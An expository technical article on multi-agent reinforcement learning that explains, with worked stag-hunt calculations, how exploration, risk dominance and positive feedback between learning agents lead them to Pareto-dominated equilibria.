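# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning converges to Pareto-dominated equilibria: exploration and uncertainty about other agents

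## Games with several equilibria and agents that learn

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that picks actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. With one agent in a fixed environment, the goal is to find the behaviour with the highest expected reward. With several agents, the reward for an action also depends on what the others do, and their behaviour changes as they learn. Researchers therefore ask whether the group settles into an equilibrium, an outcome that no agent can improve for itself by changing only its own behaviour.

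Many games have more than one equilibrium, and some are much better than others. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that an equilibrium can be suboptimal for every agent, and calls this problem by its usual name, equilibrium selection. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists it as one of four main challenges in the field. The other three are non-stationarity (the environment shifts because the other agents are learning), credit assignment (working out whose action earned a reward) and scaling to many agents.

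### The stag hunt

The stag hunt is a very small game that shows the problem. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, either can catch a hare without help, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone comes home with nothing. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with two actions, A (stag) and B (hare), which both agents choose at the same moment. The payoff matrix lists the rewards for each combination, agent 1's first:

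| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that plays B gets at least 2 whatever happens. An agent that plays A gets 4 or nothing.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In this table, (A,A) is an equilibrium because both agents get 4, and an agent that switched alone to B would get 3. (B,B) is also an equilibrium, because both get 2 and an agent that switched alone to A would get 0. (A,B) is not an equilibrium, because the first agent gets 0 and could get 2 by switching to B, and (B,A) is ruled out in the same way for the second agent. There is also a third equilibrium, in which both agents randomise, each playing A with probability 2/3. Both actions then earn 8/3 on average, so neither agent gains by changing its probabilities.

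One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. Both agents get 4 at (A,A) and 2 at (B,B), so (B,B) is a Pareto-dominated equilibrium. (A,A) is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because no other equilibrium gives any agent more.

Machine-learning papers often call (B,B) the "risk-averse" equilibrium. The name is slightly misleading, because a learner that only maximises its average reward can end up there. Some researchers do build risk aversion into their agents. In the stag hunt experiments of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), a risk-aversion parameter controls which equilibrium the agents reach. The puzzle is why learners without such a parameter reach (B,B).

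In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward. The wider class of no-conflict games requires only that all agents rank the same joint policies first. The stag hunt is not a common-payoff game, because a mismatch pays one agent 3 and the other 0, but it is a no-conflict game, because both agents get their highest payoff from the same joint action. In either class, disagreement about which joint policies are best cannot explain a bad outcome.

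### How the agents update and explore

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each of an agent's actions. In the stag hunt, the probability of A is enough to specify the policy. In tasks with many steps, a policy maps what the agent has observed so far to action probabilities, and the agent tries to increase its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted.

Learning algorithms fall into two broad families. Value-based methods keep an estimate Q(a) of what each action is worth and correct it after every try. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, use the simplest form of Q-learning, for games with no changing state:

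Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward just received and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Q(A) is 2 and α is 0.1. If the agent plays A and the partner also plays A, the reward is 4 and the estimate rises to 2.2. If the partner plays B instead, the reward is 0 and the estimate falls to 1.8. Over many rounds, the estimate tracks the average recent reward from A. The formula has no term for the partner, who affects the estimate only through r.

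Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, write the ordinary update, which all agents make at once, in a form equivalent to this:

φᵢ ← φᵢ + α · ∂Vᵢ(φ)/∂φᵢ

φᵢ denotes the parameters of agent i's policy (such as the weights of a neural network), φ all agents' parameters together, Vᵢ(φ) agent i's expected return, and α the step size. Each agent updates its parameters by gradient ascent on its own expected return, treating the other agents' policies as fixed during the step.

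In practice an agent has to estimate the slope from samples. The simplest method, REINFORCE, raises the log-probability of each action the agent took, in proportion to the return that followed. Actor-critic methods also learn a critic, which predicts the return. They then adjust the policy (the actor) to make an action more likely if the return was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower, which reduces the noise in the estimate.

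In both families, an agent in the stag hunt moves towards whichever of A or B has the higher average reward against its partner's current behaviour.

An agent also has to try actions that look poor, or it will never learn whether it has underestimated them. Three ways of doing this recur in the literature.

Under epsilon-greedy choice, the agent picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With two actions and ε at 0.2, it takes the action with the highest estimate in 90% of rounds, because half of the random picks also select that action.

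Boltzmann choice, also called softmax, grades the randomness by the estimates. The agent picks action a with probability

exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/T)

where the sum runs over all its actions and T is the temperature. Take estimates of 1 and 2. At a temperature of 10 the agent picks the better action 52% of the time, at 1 it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.1 practically always. Experimenters usually start hot and cool down. Claus and Boutilier began one set of runs at a temperature of 10,000, where choice is uniform for all practical purposes. A point at which every agent's smoothed choice fits the expected rewards that the others' smoothed choices create is a quantal response equilibrium.

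Policy-gradient agents act partly at random because they sample actions from the policy they are learning. To stop that randomness from vanishing too early, designers add an entropy bonus to the objective. The bonus is a coefficient times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the agent always does the same thing. Christianos and colleagues found it useful to start with a large coefficient and shrink it during training. For their own algorithm on three-action matrix games, they lowered it from a starting value of 4 or 20 to 0.1.

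### What each agent takes into account

Claus and Boutilier drew a distinction that the field still uses. An independent learner learns values or a policy for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In the stag hunt it keeps two values, one for A and one for B. A joint-action learner watches what the others do and learns a value for each combination, four in this game, along with beliefs about how the partner will act, which it takes from the frequencies it has seen. If it believes that the partner plays A with probability b, it values its own A at

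b · Q(A,A) + (1 − b) · Q(A,B)

and feeds that number into the same exploration rule that an independent learner would use. A joint-action learner can therefore know perfectly well that (A,A) pays 4 and still rate A below B, if it believes the partner seldom plays A.

Most current deep-learning methods for teams follow a third pattern, centralised training with decentralised execution. During training the agents share information, typically through a critic that sees the full state or every agent's observations. Afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. How much this helps with equilibrium selection depends on what the critic estimates. In the multi-agent version of advantage actor-critic that Christianos and colleagues describe, the centralised critic estimates the value of a state regardless of which joint action the agents chose. A matrix game has only one state, so the extra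 information doesn't help there.

### Why the worse equilibrium is a puzzle

Claus and Boutilier argued that in common-payoff games, both independent and joint-action Q-learners reach an equilibrium with probability approaching one. They assumed that every agent keeps sampling all its actions, that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and that exploration fades away. Their argument does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and in their experiments it was not always the best one.

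Later work supports this in stag hunts. Shcherbinin and colleagues started ordinary policy gradient from 441 pairs of policies, spaced evenly over the possible probabilities of cooperating, and it reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27% of them. That share depends on the payoffs and the grid, so it does not predict the result for the matrix above. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates exactly what happens in a stag hunt with somewhat different payoffs when agents take turns revising their action by Boltzmann choice. Hunting the stag together pays 4 each, hunting it alone pays 1, and hunting hare always pays 3. At a temperature of 0.1, the pair spends 99.995% of its time hunting hare, which is the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the one where a player loses more by deviating alone.

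Learning agents can reach the better equilibrium even when a game has several. Christianos and colleagues ran independent Q-learning and the centralised-critic method on all 21 structurally distinct two-by-two no-conflict games. Every algorithm solved the fifteen games that have a single equilibrium. In three of the other six, the two methods found the better equilibrium every time. They failed to solve the remaining three consistently over five random seeds, and those three all resemble the stag hunt. In the stag hunt experiments of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, two comparison algorithms did converge to the payoff-dominant strategy. In that version, though, an agent that hunts hare while its partner hunts stag gets 2 rather than 3, so it has less incentive to hunt hare.

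A game's equilibria also do not determine which one agents reach. In *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games*, Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rescaled and redirected the agents' learning steps in a stag hunt. This left the equilibria unchanged, but the agents now converged to the payoff-dominant one. How agents learn must therefore be at least part of the reason they reach the worse outcome.

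*DICE* (2026), a study of agents built from large language models, reports that such systems keep selecting equilibria with lower total reward. If a group reaches the worse equilibrium with at least some fixed probability in every round, its expected shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the stag hunt above, the two agents together earn 4 units less in each round at (B,B) than they would at the better equilibrium.

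Learning often takes the agents to an equilibrium where both could double their reward by moving together, but neither gains by moving alone. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in which everyone ends up worse off than necessary. In Garrido-Merchán's version of that game, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves its partner with 0. An agent therefore gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, so agents that learn to defect have learned the game correctly.

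In the stag hunt, an agent's best reply depends on what its partner does. Two agents that start at (A,A) have a reason to stay, since an agent that switched alone would receive 1 less. Selfishness explains the bad outcome in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the stag hunt, where selfish agents would stay at the good outcome if they reached it.

Christianos and colleagues argue that exploration leads agents to the Pareto-dominated equilibrium. Early in training, every policy is close to uniform, so an action that is rewarded only when the other agents match it has a lower average reward than a safe one, and each agent shifts away from it. Each shift lowers the action's average reward for the other agents too, until the whole group settles on the dominated equilibrium.

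## Risk dominance and the best reply to a random partner

The explanation that Christianos and colleagues give has three premises:

1. At the start of training, an agent's partner plays close to uniformly at random.
2. The agent shifts probability towards the action with the higher expected reward against its partner's current policy.
3. Against a uniformly random partner, the safe action has the higher expected reward.

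Together they imply that the first updates favour the safe action, but whether the agents end up at (B,B) also depends on how the early shifts compound.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute when the agents are ordinary learners, because it describes what Q-learning and policy gradients do. Premise 3 is a claim about payoffs, which anyone can check by averaging them. Premise 1 depends on where the agents' policies come from.

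### The two-thirds threshold

Let p be the probability that the partner plays A. In the running stag hunt, the expected rewards are:

- for A: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- for B: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

A uniform partner plays A with probability p = 1/2, so A earns 2 on average and B earns 2.5. A's advantage over B is 3p − 2, which is positive only if the partner plays A more than 2/3 of the time. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player plays A with this same probability of 2/3.

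A policy-gradient agent facing a uniform partner moves towards B, though slowly. Suppose it plays A with probability x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the single number it learns. The slope of its expected reward in θ is

x(1 − x)(3p − 2)

which comes to −1/8 when x and p are both 1/2. With a step size of 0.1, θ falls from 0 to −0.0125, and the probability of A falls from 0.5 to about 0.497.

That is the average direction, and a single noisy sample can push the other way. If both agents happen to play A in the first round, each gets 4, the best reward in the table, and A becomes more likely. Large batches remove most of this noise. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, use exact gradients in their analysis because a large batch of rounds estimates them closely in a one-shot game.

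A joint-action learner that believes its partner plays A half the time arrives at the same two averages.

### Harsanyi and Selten's definition

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). In a two-by-two game with two pure equilibria, each equilibrium is scored by multiplying what one player would lose by deviating from it alone by what the other player would lose by doing the same. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

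In the stag hunt, an agent that deviates alone loses 1 at (A,A) and 2 at (B,B). The product of the two agents' losses is 1 × 1 = 1 at (A,A) and 2 × 2 = 4 at (B,B), so (B,B) is risk-dominant, although (A,A) is payoff-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten recommended the payoff-dominant equilibrium in such cases, but in 1995 Harsanyi made risk dominance the criterion instead.

The product rule looks unrelated to random partners, but in a symmetric game it comes to the same thing. Write a for an agent's reward when both play A, b when it plays A alone, c when it plays B alone, and d when both play B. Both players face the same losses, so comparing products amounts to comparing single losses, and (A,A) is risk-dominant if

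a − c > d − b

This rearranges to a + b > c + d. After dividing by two, the left side is A's average reward against a partner who plays each action with probability one half, and the right side is B's. So in a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant action is always the best reply to a uniformly random partner, and premise 3 holds exactly when the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant.

The same four numbers give the threshold. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, show that A becomes the better action once the partner plays it more often than

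(d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

For the stag hunt this is 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. A threshold below one half means that (A,A) is risk-dominant, and a threshold above one half means that (B,B) is. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, has this inequality the wrong way round.)

### The learner is risk-neutral

Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, A yields 4 or 0 and B yields 3 or 2. B has both a higher average payoff and less variation, so this table alone cannot show which of these leads the learner to choose B.

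Raising the reward at (A,A) from 4 to 6 separates them. A now yields 6 or 0, which averages 3 and beats B's average of 2.5. A's reward varies even more than before, and its worst case is still 0, compared with 2 for B. An ordinary learner still shifts towards A because it responds only to the average reward.

Mohammadi and colleagues study agents that do care about risk. Their agents replace the average reward with the entropic risk measure,

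(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the uncertain reward and E denotes the average. At β = 0 this is the ordinary average. A negative β gives more weight to bad outcomes and a positive β gives more weight to good ones. Put the running stag hunt into their formulas, and the threshold of 2/3 rises to 0.96 at β = −1 and falls to 0.16 at β = 1. A fairly mild taste for risk, any β above about 0.28, is enough to make A the preferred reply to a uniform partner.

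Their main theorems concern large populations that revise their actions by noisy best response, in the limit where the noise vanishes. When the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the maximin equilibrium (the one whose actions have the best worst case), sufficiently risk-averse agents end up at the maximin equilibrium and sufficiently risk-seeking ones at the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the maximin equilibrium is (B,B), even when the reward for hunting together rises to 6. An agent with β = −1 would still choose B against a uniform partner at that reward. The term "risk-averse equilibrium" therefore fits risk-averse agents, but risk-neutral agents end up there only when its action has the higher average payoff against a uniform partner.

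### Games in which the risky action wins

If premise 3 does the work, changing the payoffs so that it fails should change what the agents learn. Consider this version:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game still has two pure equilibria, (B,B) is still Pareto-dominated, and an agent that plays A alone still gets nothing. But against a partner who picks uniformly at random, A now averages 2 and B averages 1. The products of the deviation losses are 9 for (A,A) and 1 for (B,B), and the threshold is 1/4. The learner that drifted to B in the running game drifts to A here.

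A payoff that nobody receives at either equilibrium can determine which equilibrium agents reach. Wang and colleagues use a stag hunt in which hunting together pays 2 each, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone pays r. They vary only r, calling −2 low risk, −6 medium risk and −10 high risk. The first two rows below add milder values for comparison.

| Reward for hunting alone (r) | Hunt's average against a uniform partner | Forage's average | Partner must hunt more often than | Product at (Hunt, Hunt) | Product at (Forage, Forage) |
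|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 9 |
| −6 | −2 | 1 | 7/8 | 1 | 49 |
| −10 | −4 | 1 | 11/12 | 1 | 121 |

Peysakhovich and Lerer ran randomly initialised policy-gradient agents on the same game and varied the lone hunter's payoff in the same way. That payoff affected how often the pairs learned to hunt together, even though the rewards at the two equilibria stayed the same.

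Christianos and colleagues tested 21 two-by-two games in which each agent ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) and receives the rank as its reward. Six of these games have two pure equilibria: (A,A), where both agents get 4, and (B,B). For (B,B) to be an equilibrium, an agent must get less from playing A while its partner plays B than from joining its partner in B, so its reward for playing A alone is 1 or 2. If that reward is 1, A and B both average 2.5 against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, since (4 + 1)/2 = (2 + 3)/2. If it is 2, the agent must get 3 at (B,B) and 1 for playing B alone, so A averages 3 and B averages 2.

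In all three games that independent Q-learning and the centralised-critic method failed to solve consistently, both agents face the tie. In the three that these methods solved every time, at least one agent strictly prefers A. This pattern is what we would expect from premise 3, because when there is a tie, chance differences in initialisation and sampling decide which way the agents go, so some runs should succeed and others fail. The pattern holds in all six games, but the evidence is modest because each game had only five seeds.

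One of the three tied games has the same ranking of outcomes as the running stag hunt. The two games differ only in the payoff for hunting the stag alone, which is 1 in the tied game and 0 in the running game. Lowering that payoff from 1 to 0 turns the tie into a lead for B, so the agents' ranking of outcomes does not determine which action they will learn first.

Adding partners can also change which action is the best reply to random play. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of language models playing coordination games, uses a four-player stag hunt that gives each player 10 if all four hunt stag, 3 to anyone who hunts hare, and 0 to a stag hunter if any other player hunts hare. With one partner who chooses each action with equal probability, hunting stag would average 5, compared with 3 for hare. With two such partners, the average for stag falls to 2.5, below the payoff for hare. With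 three, all of them hunt stag only one time in eight, so the average is 1.25. Each of the three would have to hunt stag more than about 67% of the time for stag to have the higher average payoff.

With more than two players, the criteria for choosing an equilibrium can also disagree. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives an example in which the risk-dominant strategy has the smaller basin of attraction, which cannot happen in symmetric two-by-two games.

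### Two agents with a common reward

When both agents receive the same reward and each has only two actions, the worse of two strict equilibria cannot be risk-dominant. Let the common reward be a at (A,A), b at (A,B), c at (B,A) and d at (B,B). Suppose (A,A) and (B,B) are both strict equilibria, meaning that either agent lowers the reward by switching alone. Then a and d are each larger than both b and c. Suppose also that (A,A) is the better equilibrium, so a > d.

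At (A,A), agent 1 loses a − c by deviating and agent 2 loses a − b. At (B,B), agent 2 loses d − c and agent 1 loses d − b. All four losses are positive. Because a > d, we have a − c > d − c and a − b > d − b, and therefore

(a − c)(a − b) > (d − c)(d − b)

So the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant.

If a mismatch gives the same payoff whichever agent plays A (b = c), both agents also prefer A against a uniformly random partner, since a + b > c + d. If b and c differ, one agent may prefer B at first. They cannot both prefer B, because agent 1's average advantage from A, (a + b − c − d)/2, and agent 2's, (a + c − b − d)/2, add up to a − d, which is positive. Both agents can start out favouring the worse equilibrium only if the game has a third action, as in the climbing and penalty games.

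This proof does not apply to the running stag hunt because the two agents' rewards can differ. An agent that abandons its partner at (A,A) loses only 1, while the partner loses all 4. If both agents instead receive the average of their two rewards, each gets 1.5 from a mismatch. Against a uniform partner, A then averages 2.75 and B averages 1.75. Peysakhovich and Lerer's remedy uses this idea by having an agent count its partner's reward along with its own. They prove that the set of starting points that lead to joint hunting grows as either agent gives more weight to the other's reward.

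### Unequal payoffs

In asymmetric games, risk dominance and the best reply to a uniform partner can come apart. The standard example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but disagree about where. Here is one version:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 9 |

An agent that deviates alone from either equilibrium loses its whole reward, so the products of the two agents' losses are 5 × 2 = 10 for (A,A) and 1 × 9 = 9 for (B,B), which makes (A,A) risk-dominant. Against a uniform partner, though, agent 1 does better with A (2.5 against 0.5) and agent 2 does better with B (4.5 against 1). If both play these best replies, they mismatch and get nothing. Neither equilibrium Pareto-dominates the other, so this is not an example of learners converging to a Pareto-dominated equilibrium. But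 in an asymmetric game, each agent's first choice has to be calculated separately, because it may not match the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Risk dominance also doesn't reliably predict where the agents end up from a uniform start. In the lecture slides *Equilibrium Selection*, the mathematician Josef Hofbauer studies replicator dynamics, in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to how far its expected reward exceeds the agent's average. He adds a constant pull towards uniform play and follows the resting point as he reduces the pull from very strong to zero. For games of this form, the path ends at whichever equilibrium has the larger sum of the square roots of the two rewards. In the table above, the sums are about 3.65 for (A,A) and 4 for (B,B), so the path leads to (B,B) even though (A,A) is risk-dominant.

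Halving all of agent 2's rewards doesn't change either agent's best replies. The products become 5 and 4.5, so (A,A) is still risk-dominant. But the sums of square roots become 3.24 and 3.12, and the path now leads to (A,A). Larger rewards produce larger updates, so an agent with larger values in its table adapts faster, and the other may follow. The product rule doesn't capture this effect because rescaling one agent's rewards multiplies both products by the same factor.

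*Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2015) uses the term "centroid dominant" for the equilibrium that replicator dynamics reach from exactly uniform play, which is the centre point of the space of policies. In the original table, (B,B) is also centroid dominant. Centroid dominance is more relevant than risk dominance to an explanation that starts from uniform policies, and the two agree in symmetric stag hunts.

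### Where the partner's policy starts

For networks trained from scratch, premise 1 usually holds. A policy network typically applies softmax to a score for each action, so the action probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Christianos and colleagues describe newly initialised policies as almost uniform, and an entropy bonus, if used, keeps them that way for longer. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, likewise treat a uniformly random start as standard for a smooth version of Q-learning. They add that if exploration stays high throughout, the agents keep randomising uniformly and never learn.

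The partner's starting policy doesn't have to be exactly uniform. If the partner's score for A exceeds its score for B by 0.1, the partner plays A 52.5% of the time. The gap would have to be about 0.69 to reach the two-thirds threshold. The tied games above have no such margin, so a gap of 0.1 is enough to determine the better reply.

It matters more when the two agents start with different probabilities of playing A. Suppose that in the running stag hunt agent 1 starts at 50% A and agent 2 at 90%. Agent 2 faces a uniform partner and shifts towards B, as the premises predict. Agent 1 faces a partner that plays A 90% of the time, so A earns it 3.6 and B only 2.9. Under replicator dynamics, agent 1's probability of A rises above two-thirds, the point at which A becomes agent 2's better reply, before agent 2's probability has fallen far. Agent 2 then shifts back towards A, and both agents converge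 to (A,A).

Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, proves that the same kind of reversal occurs in a larger game. The game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that pays each player 2 if both choose it and nothing if only one does. One player starts with a 10% probability of choosing the fourth action, and the other with about 96%. That action initially earns the second player less than any alternative, so the second player's probability of choosing it falls at first, but both players still converge on it. A first update away from the good equilibrium is not always a sign of failure, although two agents that start out identical cannot recover in this way.

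Pretrained policies violate premise 1. If an agent has already learned to play A 70% of the time, A is the better reply (2.8 against 2.7), and a partner that learns against it will move towards the stag from the first update. Language models are now the most common case. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) describes a stag hunt experiment in which the researchers add a line such as "You are risk averse" to the model's prompt and count how many times it chooses the hare in 15 decisions. When a starting policy depends on the wording of a prompt, there is no particular reason to expect it to be uniform.

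Premise 2 may fail for such agents too. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, each trial begins with a fresh prompt and an empty history, so the models' behavior over the five rounds comes from reasoning about the game rather than from accumulated updates. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), another study of language models in stag hunts, treats the theory of risk dominance as a useful reference point but warns that it does not establish that the models' beliefs change as the theory assumes. The two-thirds threshold still applies to these models because it depends only on the payoffs, but using it requires measuring how often the partner hunts stag.

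## Positive feedback and basins of attraction

In our stag hunt example, when either agent first shifts towards B, the other has a stronger reason to do the same. The game is small enough that we can calculate the whole process.

### How each agent's shift moves the other

Let x be agent 1's probability of playing A, and y agent 2's. Agent 1's expected reward is

V₁ = x · 4y + (1 − x)(2 + y)

and its slope in x is 3y − 2. By symmetry, agent 2's slope in y is 3x − 2. An agent's own probability drops out of its slope, so its incentive depends entirely on its partner. If agent 1 lowers x by 0.05, agent 2's slope falls by 0.15.

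Suppose the agents adjust these probabilities directly, adding 0.1 times the slope at every step and stopping at 0 or 1. Both start at 0.5:

| Step | Each agent's probability of A | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.385 | −0.845 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | −1.43 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −1.86 |
| 6 | 0 | −2 |

The pull towards B grows by 30% a step until the agents' probabilities of choosing A reach 0. This is because each step changes each probability by 0.1 times the slope, and the slope then changes by three times as much as the probability did. If agent 2 stayed at 0.5 throughout, agent 1's slope would remain −0.5, and agent 1 would take ten steps instead of six to give up A.

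In this run, the feedback only speeds up a change that each agent would have made anyway, but it can also reverse the direction in which an agent is moving. If agent 1 starts at 0.5 and agent 2 at 0.7, agent 1's slope is +0.1, so it moves towards A and reaches 0.51. Agent 2's slope is −0.5, so it drops to 0.65, which is below the two-thirds threshold. From then on agent 1's slope is also negative, and both agents end at B. If agent 2 had stayed at 0.7, agent 1 would have learned to hunt the stag.

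An agent's gradient depends only on the difference its own action makes to its reward. At (A,A) that difference is 1, and the other 3 units of the reward of 4 come from the partner's choice. Subtracting 3 from an agent's reward whenever its partner plays A therefore leaves its slope at 3y − 2, and it takes the same steps. But the game now pays 1 each at (A,A), 2 each at (B,B) and nothing for a mismatch, so the same path to (B,B) ends at the better equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras (2016) point out this equivalence in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* for a stag hunt that pays 5 for hunting together.

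### How many starting points lead to the stag

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Adding the two slopes gives 3(x + y − 4/3), so x + y rises if it starts above 4/3 and falls if it starts below. Subtracting them gives −3(x − y), so the gap between x and y shrinks. The line x + y = 4/3 is therefore the boundary between the basins. Agents that start exactly on it approach the mixed equilibrium at (2/3, 2/3), but any disturbance sends them to one side or the other.

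The pairs (x, y) fill a unit square, and the starting points above the line form a right triangle whose two short sides are 2/3 long. Its area is 2/9, so about 22% of starting points lead to (A,A) and 78% to (B,B). The same argument works for any symmetric stag hunt. If A becomes the better reply once the partner plays it with probability p, the boundary is x + y = 2p. When p is at least 1/2, the basin of (A,A) has area 2(1 − p)².

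These figures assume that agents adjust their probabilities directly, and other learning rules give different ones. Under replicator dynamics, an agent's probability changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times its slope, so an agent that is nearly certain of its action changes slowly. Panageas and Piliouras calculated the exact basins for their stag hunt, which has the same slopes as the running game. They found a quantity that stays constant along every path, in effect the ratio of x²(1 − x) to y²(1 − y). Their boundary is the curve

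y = ½(1 − x + √(1 + 2x − 3x²))

and the good basin covers 26.36% of starting points.

The starting point x = 0.3, y = 0.95 shows where the extra 4 percentage points come from. Agent 1's slope is 0.85 and agent 2's is −1.1. If both adjust their probabilities directly, agent 2's probability of playing A falls faster than agent 1's rises, and they end at B. Under replicator dynamics, agent 1's probability rises at a rate of about 0.18 while agent 2's falls at only 0.05. Agent 1's probability passes two-thirds before agent 2's falls below it, so they end at A.

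A softmax policy changes even more slowly near certainty. The slope with respect to the policy's score already contains a factor of x(1 − x), and converting a change in score into a change in probability multiplies it by the same factor again. Solving for the boundary numerically gives a size of about 30% for the good basin.

All three rules lead to the same outcome when both agents start on the same side of the threshold. If both play A less than two-thirds of the time, both slopes stay negative. If both play it more often, both slopes stay positive. The learning rule affects the outcome only when one agent starts above the threshold and the other below, as they do in 4/9 of the square.

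*Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) treats direct gradient steps and replicator dynamics as two members of one family. It proves that, in a class of symmetric two-by-two games, direct gradient steps reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium from more starting points than replicator dynamics do if and only if that equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Neither rule is therefore better at finding good equilibria in general. In the running game, where the payoff-dominant equilibrium is not risk-dominant, direct steps reach it from 22% of starting points and replicator dynamics from 26%. In the version with 3 subtracted, (B,B) is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and direct steps reach it from 78% of starting points and replicator dynamics from 74%.

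The rate at which agents adjust their policies can change the basins of attraction, and therefore how likely each equilibrium is, without changing the set of equilibria. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) finds this for a value-based method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents remember one round. For some payoffs, a cooperative equilibrium backed by the threat of defection exists alongside one in which both agents always defect.

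### Where training actually starts

A basin's area equals the probability of success only if every pair of starting policies is equally likely, but a policy network normally starts close to uniform. If both agents start with a probability of A between 0.4 and 0.6, both are below two-thirds, so exact gradients always take them to B. For such networks, the 22% to 30% figures greatly overestimate the chance of success, which can come only from sampling noise.

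Wang and colleagues trained value-based agents on the stag hunt in which hunting together gives a reward of 2 and foraging gives 1. The agents were independent deep Q-networks, which estimate action values with a neural network. Over 1,024 random initialisations, they learned to hunt together in 25.4% of runs when the reward for hunting alone was −2, in 8.6% when it was −6 and in none when it was −10.

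The agents' exploration settings may explain this. They choose epsilon-greedily, with ε starting at 0.3, so an agent whose untrained network happens to favour hunting hunts 85% of the time, and one whose network favours foraging hunts 15% of the time. Both networks should favour hunting in about a quarter of runs. At a payoff of −2, hunting is the better reply once the partner hunts more than 75% of the time, so both agents can keep hunting in those runs, and 25.4% is almost exactly a quarter. At −6 the threshold is 87.5%, just above the 85% at which a partner that favours hunting starts. At −10 it is 91.7%. This explanation is an inference from the settings, but if it is right, premise 1 does not describe these agents, because many of them start with a strong preference and the partner's exploration is enough to undo it.

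Wang and colleagues then let agents give each other part of their rewards during training. They prove that this creates no new pure equilibrium in a one-shot game, because giving a reward away always lowers the giver's own payoff. Gifting still changed how often learning ended in joint hunting. With gifts of 10, the share of such runs rose from 8.6% to 21.4% at a lone-hunting payoff of −6, and from zero to 19.0% at −10. At −2 it fell slightly, from 25.4% to 22.0%.

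### What local convergence theorems promise

Theorems about the convergence of policy gradient can sound more reassuring than they are. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, study games with many states, in which the agents' actions also affect which state comes next. They call an equilibrium π* stable if

⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ < 0

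for every other joint policy π close to it, where v(π) collects all the agents' slopes. Roughly, the combined update has to point towards the equilibrium. They prove that around each stable equilibrium there is a neighbourhood from which policy gradient converges to it with a probability as close to one as desired, provided the steps are small enough. The result covers REINFORCE, whose gradient estimates are noisy. For equilibria without randomisation, a modified version of the algorithm arrives exactly at the equilibrium after finitely many steps.

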